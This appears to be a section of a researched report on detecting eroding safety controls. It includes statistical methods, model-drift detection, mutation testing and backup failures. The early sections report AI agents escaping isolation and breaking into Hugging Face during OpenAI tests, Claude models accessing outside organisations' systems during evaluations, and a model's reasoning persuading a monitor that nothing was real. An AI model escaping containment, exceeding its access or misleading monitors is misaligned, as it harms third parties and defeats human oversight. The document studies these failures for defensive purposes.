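OpenAI writes in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it uses "should". Outsiders cannot easily check either version. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed only the events of 7–13 July, so the public account of the missed warnings in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

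### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI stopped using the research model, paused some training of models it planned to release, and in late August still had its largest planned training run on hold. It also announced changes that address several of the failures above:

- **Isolation.** OpenAI is adding separate layers of protection, so that a fault in one shared service does not by itself open a route to the internet.
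- **Monitoring.** Programs must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation.
- **Stopping.** When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- **Escalation.** New rules specify which teams must respond to misbehaviour by a model, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.
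- **Training.** OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

The 30-minute rule is the most direct response to the decision of 27 June. It requires staff to have a reason to continue, rather than a reason to stop. They could hardly have called the alert a false alarm on 27 June, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe, and a network alert from a hacking test might not have.

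OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for and had used the investigation to improve how well its monitors recognised this kind of behaviour, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder for them to catch.

OpenAI still plans to measure dangerous abilities without blocking classifiers, and relies on stronger isolation to make that safe. This is reasonable, given the tests' purpose. But neither account mentions an expiry date that would require someone to justify the exemption again as models improve.

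### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had deliberately left its product safeguards off. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break through any isolation, because a misunderstanding with the partner had left internet access on. Anthropic believed it was off, had told the models so, and did not discover the error until this search. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, partly because the models had written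 that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that some had acted recklessly. If Anthropic had stopped at its first explanation, it might have corrected the internet settings and left the models' behaviour alone. The case also suggests a limit to OpenAI's main remedy, because one of Anthropic's new reasoning monitors would have missed the most serious incident after the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real.

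### The regulatory response

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Fifteen US states had already told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The European Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, or possibly in January. Two days later, the Commission still said publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its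 yearly sales, but these enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August, after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

It is unclear whether the Act covers internal tests. It exempts research, and The Next Web notes that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research prototype. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case may also be stronger because the incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

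KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. To judge OpenAI's risk assessment from before July, the Commission would also need to know when the company exempted these tests from its product safeguards and whether anyone reconsidered the exemption as the models improved.

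## Detecting slow erosion from incident counts and repeated tests

In most of the cases so far, a failure or many complaints revealed that a control had weakened. An organisation can look for the weakening earlier by counting incidents, or by repeating a test and comparing the results. Both methods need more data than people often expect.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a team has made 1,000 releases since it dropped a review, and none has failed. If each release fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the team can rule out any failure rate that would make its clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out solves

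(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 releases the limit is 0.3%, so the team could still expect up to three failures in the next 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have had no deaths or complications in their endoscopic operations. They gave it for series of more than 30. For ten clean releases the rule gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

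The rule also applies to periods of time. A year without a serious incident is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. This is the earlier formula for quiet months, rearranged. A single failure in *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Only trials that could have exposed the problem count towards *n*. The 1,000 releases must come after the team dropped the review and must resemble future releases. Google's faulty quota check never ran during its regional rollout, so *n* for that code was zero, however many requests each region handled.

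The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. In an invented example, a team has run 100 trials of a new backup program without a failure, which gives a limit of 3%, and knows from years of records that the old program fails 1% of the time. If the team compares 3% with 1%, it will keep the old program, even if similar new programs almost never fail. The comparison should also include what the team knows about those similar programs.

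### How long it takes to notice a rise

A team that does have incidents can ask whether they are becoming more frequent. Suppose managers want an 80% chance of noticing a rise, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The square root of a random count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its average. If the team expects *E* incidents at the old rate, and the rate has since risen by a factor of *k*, then the period is long enough when

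√(*kE*) − √*E* = ½ × (1.645 + 0.842)

Here 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.842 provides the 80% chance of detection. Solving for *E* gives

*E* = (1.24 / (√*k* − 1))²

To detect a doubling of the incident rate, the managers would wait until the number of incidents expected at the old rate, *E*, reached about nine, and raise the alarm if they had counted 15 or more. This test would give a false alarm 4% of the time if the rate had not changed, and would detect a doubling 79% of the time.

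| Rise in the rate | Incidents expected at the old rate | Wait at one serious incident a year | Wait at ten near misses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 3 | 3 years | 9 days |
| Doubles | 9 | 9 years | 27 days |
| Rises by half | 31 | 31 years | 3 months |
| Rises by a tenth | 650 | 650 years | 5 years |

After nine years at the doubled rate, the organisation would have had about 18 serious incidents, nine more than at the old rate. Few managers stay in one job that long. These waits are underestimates because they assume managers know the old rate exactly. If managers have to estimate it from an earlier period of equal length, each period must be about twice as long.

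### Do near misses predict serious failures?

The last column of the table is the main argument for leading indicators. That argument depends on near misses rising in step with serious failures, an assumption safety researchers have disputed for decades.

The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and in 1931 published a ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries to every major one. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce the major injuries at the top. Later critics could not check the ratio because nobody could find the original records.

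Evidence is mixed on whether less severe injuries predict deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years and found that less severe injuries at a site predicted later deaths there, though more severe injuries predicted them better. In Finnish construction, however, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths tended to be higher when total accidents were lower.

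The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people, shows how an accident pyramid, which uses minor accidents to gauge the risk of major ones, can mislead. BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. However, precautions against injuries such as tripping on stairs do not prevent process failures such as the overfilling of a tower with fuel, which led to the explosion.

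These findings are easier to reconcile if each hazard has its own pyramid. A near miss is then useful if it could have become the feared failure with slightly worse luck. For the online shop that dropped its second reviewer, a good indicator would be the number of serious mistakes that tests catch after the remaining reviewer has approved the code. The shop would learn almost nothing from counting spelling mistakes in its documentation.

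Changes in reporting can also distort incident counts. Suppose real near misses double from 10 to 20 a month after a loosening, but staff who fear blame now report 30% of them instead of 60%. The count stays at six a month. A campaign to encourage reporting could double the count while the danger stays the same. Pilots filed far more near-collision reports when they had immunity from prosecution, presumably because they were more willing to report, not because they were flying worse.

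Fear of blame doesn't distort automatic counts, such as the number of releases that a program had to undo. But these counts still shift when engineers improve the detector or the team releases more often. A team can allow for more frequent releases by counting near misses per release as well as per month. It can partly check for the effect of a better detector by having someone examine a small random sample of all changes every month in the same way.

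### Adding up small excesses

A manager who waits for one alarming week can miss a long run of slightly bad ones. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954 to detect such runs. Each week the manager adds the new count to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The chart signals a possible problem when the total passes a threshold.

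The allowance depends on the normal rate and the rate the manager fears. If four near misses a week is normal and eight would be dangerous, the allowance is

(8 − 4) / ln(8/4) ≈ 5.77

A count of 5.77 would fit both rates equally well, so anything higher is evidence for the dangerous one. With a threshold of 10, five moderately bad weeks are enough to raise the alarm:

| Week | Near misses | Change in total | Running total |
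|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 9 | +3.23 | 4.46 |
| 3 | 8 | +2.23 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 6 | +0.23 | 6.92 |
| 5 | 10 | +4.23 | 11.15 |

A manager who reacted only to weeks with 11 or more near misses would have done nothing.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. If the counts are random and independent, a standard theorem guarantees that this chart runs at least 2ʰ weeks on average before a false alarm, where *h* is the threshold. The delays below are approximate.

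| Threshold | Average delay after the rate doubles | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 weeks | At least 32 weeks |
| 10 | 5 weeks | At least 1,024 weeks, or about 20 years |
| 15 | 7 weeks | At least 32,768 weeks, or over 600 years |

Two more weeks of delay is a small drawback given so many fewer false alarms. Real charts do worse than this because incidents often cluster. The chart is also much less sensitive to rises smaller than the one it was designed for. If the rate goes from four a week to five, the total still falls by 0.77 in an average week, and the alarm may not sound for years.

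### How a moving baseline hides erosion

Managers often recalculate what is normal from recent data. Suppose near misses start at four a week and increase by 2% a month, and so double in three years. If the manager compares each month with the average of the previous six, the current rate is only ever about 7% above the baseline. By the formula above, detecting a rise that small takes more than 1,000 expected incidents. Each month has between 17 and 35, so the manager could make this comparison for the whole three years without getting a convincing warning.

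With the normal rate fixed at four a week, the average weekly count passes the allowance of 5.77 after about a year and a half, and the CUSUM total then tends to climb. A few bad weeks may well trigger the alarm before the average reaches the allowance. NASA's engineers used a kind of moving baseline when they compared each flight's seal damage with the damage they had already accepted.

A fixed baseline goes out of date when the organisation grows or changes its work, and someone then has to reset it. If that person records the date and reason for each reset, a later investigator can at least see how often the organisation changed the baseline, and in which direction.

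### How many tasks it takes to compare two models

AI companies can repeat a test far more often than they have serious incidents. Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of tasks and a new version solves 57%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, each version needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 tasks

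This assumes that each version gets its own random set of tasks. One set may happen to be harder, and the calculation has to allow for that. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the difficulty cancels out and only the tasks on which they disagree matter. With *f* as the share of such tasks, the number required is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / 0.03²

If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough. If they disagree on 20%, about 1,740 are needed. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on 49% of tasks, and the number needed would return to about 4,200.

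In a hypothetical test, an old and a new version attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The old version solves 600 and the new one 570. On 65 tasks only the old version succeeds, and on 35 only the new one does. If neither version were better, each would be equally likely to win any of these 100 tasks, and the new version would lose 65 or more of them only 0.2% of the time. An analyst who ignored that both versions attempted the same tasks would put the chance of such a drop at about 9% and might dismiss it.

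This coin-toss comparison is a form of the 1947 McNemar's test. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied it to cheaper ways of running language models. When they reran an unchanged model or moved it to different hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, but the test correctly detected no decline. Storing part of the model's working memory at lower precision reduced accuracy by only 0.79 percentage points over about 25,000 questions, but an equally good model would have had only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of dropping that much.

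Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of about 0.3 points in a larger model, and they present it as evidence of their method's sensitivity. That result is less secure because they report a decline if any one of three tests is significant at the 5% level, so the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 15%. In this case the strongest of the three tests gave a p-value of 0.025.

They also suggest removing questions whose results never change in repeated runs, which nearly halved one large test set while keeping most of the informative questions. This saves money, but it also removes the questions the model always gets right. If a new fault made the model fail one of these, the test would miss it, so it seems wise to run the full set occasionally.

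*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparisons because they add statistical power without extra testing. But it is easy to plan one with too few tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five common sample-size tools and found that a tempting shortcut in three of them gives about half the required number of tasks, which was 1,028 in the paper's example. Coding agents' results also vary between attempts, which raises the share of tasks on which the paired results disagree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula that allows for several attempts at each question, so a team can work out whether more attempts or more questions would help more.

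### Has a hosted model changed?

Most customers reach a model through a provider's online endpoint and cannot inspect the model itself. Running a full benchmark every hour would be expensive, but a test that detects only whether anything has changed can cost far less.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model by sending it a single letter, "x", and asking for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the method compares their averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

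One study monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details, so the true number of changes is unknown.

The method used by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compares each day's hourly samples from an endpoint with the previous day's, and raises an alarm only if the difference is unusually large compared with that endpoint's recent differences. This works well for detecting a sudden replacement, but because the baseline moves each day, a provider that made many tiny changes might never trigger an alarm. They mention CUSUM as an alternative that others could try.

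In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only a model's ordinary output, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned probabilities. With randomness switched off, a model should always choose the most likely next token. But on a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences change the answer from one run to the next. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, so that it gives the same answer every time.

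The researchers used up to five such prompts for each endpoint. They collected 50 answers to each as a fixed reference, then three more answers a day. If a tie is even, three answers will match by luck a quarter of the time, so one prompt proves little. For all five prompts to do this on the same day, the chance is

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

A shift also had to last at least four days to count. Of 53 endpoints, 8 changed within 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to a completely different model.

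*You've Changed* (2025) instead compares statistics of longer text samples. Its method also detected changes caused by subtle prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the model's input.

All of these methods can date a change, which helps a customer trying to explain a failure, but they cannot show whether the change did any harm. For example, a provider may have moved the model to new hardware without making its answers worse. These methods might also miss a fault like Claude Code's caching error, which occurred in the software around the model and only after an hour of inactivity.

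### Daily benchmarks of coding agents

Independent trackers try to measure quality directly. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. The tracker uses Anthropic's command-line program, so it could detect a fault in the harness as well as in the model. It also publishes how much the pass rate must change for a result to be statistically significant.

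| Tasks | Time to collect at 50 a day | Change needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.8 points |
| 350 | 1 week | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.3 points |

The tracker can reliably detect only drops larger than these thresholds. If the true pass rate fell by exactly 13.8 points, the score on a given day would cross the threshold only about half the time. For an 80% chance of crossing it, the drop would have to be nearly 20 points. The daily threshold also appears to be calculated as if the normal pass rate were known, which is fair if that rate comes from a long history but not if a reader compares one day with another.

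Claude Code's length limit lasted four days, long enough for 200 tasks, which is far too few to detect a loss like the 3% that Anthropic found only when it ran broader tests. A tracker that checks for significance at the 5% level every day will also flag an unchanged agent about 18 times a year, and users who already suspect that the product has become worse could take any of those flags as proof.

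*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on models from seven companies each day, for less than $50 in total. In the second half of August 2026, scores moved enough from day to day that the top three models often swapped places. Chance would produce some of this movement. If an unchanged model gets a different result on 10% of 100 tasks from one day to the next, its score will typically move by about three points.

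OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse during a nine-day trial in July, and on 29 July OpenAI reported changes to the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest the two may be connected. The timing fits, but nine days of small tests are weak evidence that the model declined and even weaker evidence of the cause.

The time of the test may matter as well. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term decline across its 6,930 answers, but about 20% of the variation in its average score followed daily and weekly cycles, whose highest and lowest points differed by 14% of the full scale. They suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, though they had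 no direct evidence of this.

The study covers one model and one problem, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But a tester who ran the old version on a Sunday night and the new one on a Monday afternoon could mistake the cycle for a decline. Running both versions at the same time avoids this. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can compare results from whole weeks.

### When a stable score hides a change

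More data will not help if the test does not exercise the part of the model that has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied changes in a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or seeks more resources than a task needs, and used an AI judge to classify the answers.

Kaplan first compared every model with itself and found that two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about self-interest. A difference of that size between two versions would therefore be little evidence of a real change. With 30 of these questions, each in six wordings, the smallest shift the test could reliably detect ranged from roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving that minimum would take four times as many questions. A better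 judge would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models.

Kaplan then trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Share of training advice that was harmful | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
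|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A company that tested the 75% copy only with reasoning on would have found no clear change. If it later switched reasoning off to save money, the bad behaviour would appear at once, and an investigator would probably blame the new setting. But the switch would only have triggered a dormant defect caused by the earlier harmful training.

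An overall score can also hide a change in one area. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though answers about self-interest became clearly worse. A company that tracks only the overall score could therefore miss the erosion of one important control.

Kaplan deliberately caused these changes in small models, so the results do not show how often ordinary updates cause similar changes. But running the same questions with reasoning on and off, and recording each kind of behaviour separately, takes little effort.

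## Testing the controls themselves and tracing a failure to its cause

An organisation that only counts incidents has to wait until a failure gets past its controls to learn that they have weakened. Testing a control directly can be much faster, because the tester introduces a fault and sees whether the control catches it.

Suppose the online shop in the invented example had been planting five deliberate mistakes a week in proposed code changes and removing them before release. Two reviewers together catch 90% of planted mistakes, and one reviewer catches 70%. Reviewers would catch about 36 of the last 40 mistakes before the shop drops its second review, and about 28 of the next 40. If the catch rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. The shop would have this result eight weeks after dropping the review, whereas its first double refund came after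 eight months. But it would need to have started planting mistakes before the change, because 28 out of 40 would be hard to interpret without an earlier figure.

### Planted faults

Mutation testing checks software tests by planting mistakes automatically. A program makes a small change to working code, such as deleting a statement, and runs the existing tests. If they all pass, they would probably miss a similar real mistake in the same place. Google shows programmers these undetected faults during code review so that they can write better tests.

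*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had fixed. For about 70% of them, the tests in use before the fix would have missed a planted fault that the updated tests caught. A programmer who had seen that planted fault and written a test for it would have had a good chance of catching the real bug. The old tests already ran the code in question, so checking only how much code they ran would not have revealed the problem.

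Mutation testing is less useful for the other 30% of bugs. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of them and found that 23, including some subtle configuration errors, had no obvious planted equivalent. Tests also improved over time in files where programmers saw more planted faults, but teams had chosen to join the scheme and may already have been keener on testing.

Planting faults to test the tests can take a lot of computing. Checking the 1,502 bugs took nearly 400,000 planted faults and over 33 million runs of groups of tests. For everyday use, Google plants at most one fault per line, and only in newly changed code. Programmers' attention is also limited. At first they judged 85% of the planted faults unproductive, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), and Google now filters out many such faults.

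Airports use planted faults to test security officers. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the officer notices. A newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which the share of planted items that officers found fell by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. This supports the idea that a heavy workload can weaken a human control that nobody has changed. The studies of AI-assisted coding provided only indirect evidence of this effect in code review.

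Measuring such a small decline takes a lot of data. If officers normally find 80% of planted items, reliably detecting a fall to 78% takes about 6,500 images in each period, by the formula used earlier to compare two models. No single officer sees that many in a few shifts, which is why *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data. The images also have to be realistic. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* notes that some look artificial, and an officer who learns to spot the editing could score well without getting better at finding real bombs.

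AI companies could test their monitors in a similar way, by mixing records of known misbehaviour into the transcripts the monitors read. Past incidents are a good source, since Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the company's most serious incident. A monitor that catches every old incident may still miss a new kind, so companies would have to keep adding examples.

### GitLab's missing backups

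GitLab runs a website where programmers store and manage code. On 31 January 2017, an engineer meant to clear the standby copy of GitLab's database but deleted files from the main database instead. The engineer stopped within a second or two of noticing, but about 300 GB was already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what staff found when they looked for a copy to restore.

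| Possible source of a copy | What staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup | The storage was empty, because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error |
| Standby database | Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair it |
| Daily copies of whole disks | GitLab had not turned these on for its database servers, assuming the other backups were enough |
| Copies made for a test system | One was about six hours old |

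The backup program had been sending e-mails about its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication, so staff saw no warnings. A safer arrangement is to expect a message after every successful backup and alert somebody when none arrives. Then a fault in the e-mail system also raises an alarm.

The six-hour-old copy existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for an unrelated experiment that afternoon. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes instead of about six. The loss affected at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. The site was down for about 18 hours, mostly because the copy was on slow disks.

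The mistaken deletion was the trigger, but GitLab decided to concentrate on recovery rather than on making the command harder to run. It reasoned that a safer delete command would not protect it from a corrupted disk. It also showed engineers more clearly which server they were using.

Anyone who had tried to restore a backup would have found the empty storage almost at once. GitLab said nobody tested the procedure regularly because nobody was responsible for it. If a backup is equally likely to break on any day and staff test it every *T* days, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, or about two weeks with a monthly test and half a day with a daily one. GitLab has not said when its backups began to fail, so we don't know how long the fault went unnoticed.

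GitLab now restores its main databases automatically every day to check that the backups work. It also holds drills, called Game Days, in which staff practise recovering from a disaster and compare their recovery time and data loss with targets. The daily test mainly uses computing time, while a drill takes up staff time, and a mistake during one can cause an outage. A successful restore is strong evidence that the backup works that day. It is harder to show that drills shorten real outages, because organisations that hold them probably also prepare better in other ways.

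### Comparison groups that last for months

A restore test produces a result within hours, but loosening some controls affects people's behaviour only gradually. A company can measure a gradual effect by keeping the old control for a random share of users or teams, loosening it for everyone else, and comparing the groups months later.

Facebook ranked posts for a small, random group of users with fewer of its usual quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, according to an internal Facebook document cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). After two years, they were less active than other users. A manager judging the experiment after a month could easily have removed the controls for everyone. The result fits a belief among platform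 specialists, recorded in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), that many quality controls make users more likely to stay.

Much of the method online companies use for such studies comes from Google's search-advertising team. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether people who see more or worse ads learn to ignore them. Simply comparing two groups for months did not work well. A group that sees more ads behaves differently partly because of the current page and partly because of what its members have learned. The effect of the current page is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and other changes to the site.

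They therefore added another group, which they drew afresh each day:

| Group | Page today | Page on earlier days |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Old | Old |
| Long-term group | New | New |
| Daily group | New | Almost always old |

The long-term and daily groups see the same page today, so any difference between them comes from what they saw before. Suppose the new page has more ads and, in invented numbers, the long-term group clicks 47 ads per 1,000 searches after three months while the daily group clicks 50. People in the long-term group have therefore learned to click about 6% less. Google could also check the result at the end by showing both original groups the old page, since any remaining difference would again come from what they saw before.

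Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. In ten trials that changed the number of ads or how Google ranked them, this willingness moved gradually towards a new level. Although a short test would have favoured more ads, Google then cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

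These studies usually lasted about three months each, and they are expensive because the company has to keep two versions of the product working throughout. Detecting rare harms also requires large groups. If loosening a control doubles serious incidents from one to two a month per 100,000 users, then under the earlier formula the company would need about 300,000 users in each group for six months to detect the increase.

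Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook also withholds all its experimental changes from a group of users. Comparing this group with other users can reveal the combined effect of hundreds of small changes that each looked harmless, the kind of drift that Rasmussen described, but it cannot show which changes did the damage.

### When a comparison group is unethical

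In the example with 300,000 users in each group, the group with the loosened control would have about 36 serious incidents and the other about 18. The company can compensate customers if the incidents are wrong refunds, but if they are injuries, running the trial to learn whether the control works means accepting about 18 extra injuries.

Withholding a safeguard is hardest to defend when there is already good evidence that it prevents serious or irreversible harm. Meta leaves a small sample of banned content online for up to seven days to measure how well it enforces its content rules, but it never delays action on severe violations such as child sexual exploitation. The seven-day limit protects users, but it also means the test cannot measure the effects of longer exposure.

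If a company has already decided to loosen a control for everyone, keeping the old control for a random tenth of users exposes fewer people to the change. Any ethical objection would then be to loosening the control rather than comparing the two groups. When a company can't give a new safeguard to everyone at once, it can choose the order at random and compare early and late groups without deliberately delaying anyone's protection.

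Clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal user or quickly refer the person elsewhere, so a trial comparing the two approaches would not clearly withhold a safeguard from either group. It would still need independent ethical review, human help for people in both groups, and a rule for stopping early.

### How long to wait before a full release

Most online experiments last two weeks or less. A soak period or gradual rollout is usually short too, and it can reveal only effects that appear within that time. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a company would see the following share of it:

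| Length of trial | Share of the eventual effect |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 7% |
| 1 week | 15% |
| 2 weeks | 28% |
| 1 month | 50% |
| 3 months | 88% |

Two weeks is often enough to make the right decision, though. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft found no experiment where a clear effect in one direction had become a clear effect in the other. Specialists from 15 platforms told Sigerson and colleagues that such reversals are rare, except in certain cases, such as changes to content quality and prices.

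This evidence is reassuring, but it may understate the problem for safety controls. Companies usually stop an experiment early if the result looks bad. If the decline in Facebook's experiment took most of the two years, two months would have been too short to reveal it. These experiments also mainly measured how much people used a product, not how often something went seriously wrong.

The amount of traffic also matters. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and one request in a million sets off a new fault. A rollout to 1% of traffic handles 300,000 requests in three days, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

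1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

At 10% of traffic, the chance is 95%. But a fault that occurs only under a particular condition, such as the end of the financial year, will not appear in either trial. Google Cloud's regional rollout, for example, never ran the faulty quota check. Testers have to create such conditions deliberately. Some overload failures occur only under full traffic, so a trial on a small share of servers may miss them.

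Waiting also delays useful changes and repairs. A team that makes 20 changes a week and soaks each for two weeks always has about 40 on partial release, and some may interfere with one another. The team could reserve long soak periods for changes that loosen a control, but it would have to recognise them, and Anthropic's engineers did not recognise that the caching change was one.

### Searching 160 suspects

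With 20 changes a week and a lag of up to eight weeks, a failure could come from any of 160 changes. Programmers can find the one that caused it quickly by bisection. They test the version halfway through the list. If the fault is already there, the change that caused it is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Each test halves the list, so finding one change among 160 takes at most eight tests, since 2⁸ is 256. The manual for Git, the most widely used system for recording code changes, has an example in which searching 675 versions takes roughly ten steps.

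Bisection works well when a test reliably shows the fault. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023), a study by Google engineers, examined 13,600 cases in which a test had started to fail. When a change had caused the failure, simple bisection found it about 96% of the time. But in about 40% of cases, the test had failed at random and no change was responsible. Repeating every test catches many of these false alarms, but further repeats keep adding computing time after the accuracy has levelled off.

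Henderson and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each change had caused the failure, and the probability that none had, and updated these estimates after each test. This raised accuracy to about 97.5% when one of the changes was the cause, and improved it much more when none was. Investigators of any failure could usefully consider that none of the changes they suspect may have caused it.

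Faults that appear only occasionally make bisection take many more runs. If a fault shows up in one run out of five, it takes 14 clean runs to be 95% sure that a version is free of it, so a bisection with eight steps could require over 100 runs. V8's *Flake bisect*, a guide for engineers working on Google's JavaScript engine, warns that bisection can also fail when the change that caused the fault is too old or the old versions are no longer available. Both are more likely after a long lag.

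Delay is an even greater obstacle when the harm takes time to develop. If each version must run for eight weeks before the damage appears, eight tests in a row take 64 weeks. Testing seven versions side by side divides the list into eight parts each time, so the search takes only three rounds, or 24 weeks. But if damage has accumulated, for example in stored data or a worn machine, going back to the old version does not remove it, so each test has to start from a clean copy of the data or an undamaged machine.

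Bisection can also give a misleading result when more than one change contributed to the failure. The alternative is to start from the current version and remove changes one at a time, which may take 160 tests instead of eight.

| Cause of the fault | Bisection finds | Removing one change at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| One change | That change | That change |
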